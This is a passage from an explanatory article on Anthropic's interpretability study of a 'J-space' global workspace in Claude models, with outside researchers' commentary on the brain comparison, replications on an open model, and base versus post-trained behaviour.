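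However, the division between flexible and automatic tasks is not always clear. A summary by Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. But removing the J-space lowered Sonnet 4.5's score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The same happened with translation and shift ciphers. Whether a task involves choosing an answer or producing one may therefore matter as much as whether it is automatic or flexible. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that "automatic" could just mean that a task doesn't need the J-space, which would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass it true by definition. They say they can't yet predict which tasks will need it.

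### Reactions to the brain comparison

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They think a workspace may develop in both brains and models because it is a good way to process information flexibly. They have a stake in the result, since it favours their theory.

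They also describe important differences. In the brain, activity circulates through loops that can sustain a thought, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. The theory predicts that the brain's workspace has its own neurons with long connections, but the J-space shares its neurons with everything else the model represents. Claude also has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting change in its weights.

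Dehaene and Naccache initially objected that the study hadn't shown ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Anthropic's researchers later tested this with sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a mathematical blend of two country names. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled near one country or the other. The workspace's capacity was another concern, because 25 active directions is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. But many of the directions represent related words, and when the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time.

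Dehaene and Naccache also see a likely parallel between Haiku's incorrect account of how it adds and the mistaken explanations people often give of their own thinking. In choice blindness experiments, for example, participants fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose, and may then justify the choice they never made. The mismatch between Haiku's explanation and its computation is therefore only weak evidence that its reasoning is unlike ours.

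Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, separate three claims:

- Some of a model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- These representations form a single, connected stream.
- The stream works like the workspace in the theory, by connecting specialized modules and broadcasting the same information to all of them.

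Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim but not yet enough for the other two. The J-space might be a collection of largely unrelated representations that become available in different ways. The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so it is less surprising that they influence many parts of the network. Butlin and colleagues also note that the study didn't find clearly separate modules, which are central to the traditional theory.

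Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and his work on Othello-GPT showed how much the choice of labels matters. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but offers no strong opinion on whether it is a global workspace. His team repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the main pattern in translation and in recognizing misspelled words, but not in poetry or arithmetic. Those failures may be due to the team's own errors or the model's weaker abilities.

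On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better in Qwen than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suggests these questions may have been too easy. For instance, a model might name the capital of the country that makes champagne by combining a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city, without first identifying France. Such a shortcut is hard to reconcile with the result in Claude, where swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth.

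Nanda also distinguishes finding the values a model stores from finding how it calculates them. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. This is the order a person would follow and good evidence of step-by-step calculation inside the network. But the lens doesn't show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21.

Gurnee and colleagues also found the workspace in a base model, and concluded that next-token prediction alone is enough to produce it. Post-training seems to add the assistant's point of view. For example, when a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the post-trained model's J-space contained "dangerous" while the model was still processing the message, whereas the base model's contained words such as "pain".

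This supports the loose reading of "next-token prediction alone" but can't establish the strict one, because Anthropic hasn't published the training data, which may include solutions written by other models. The main swap experiments also used post-trained models, so they don't show that the base model reasons with its workspace equally well. Gurnee and colleagues don't know when in pretraining the workspace appears, or whether it develops gradually or suddenly. Researchers could find out by testing saved copies of a model from different points in pretraining.
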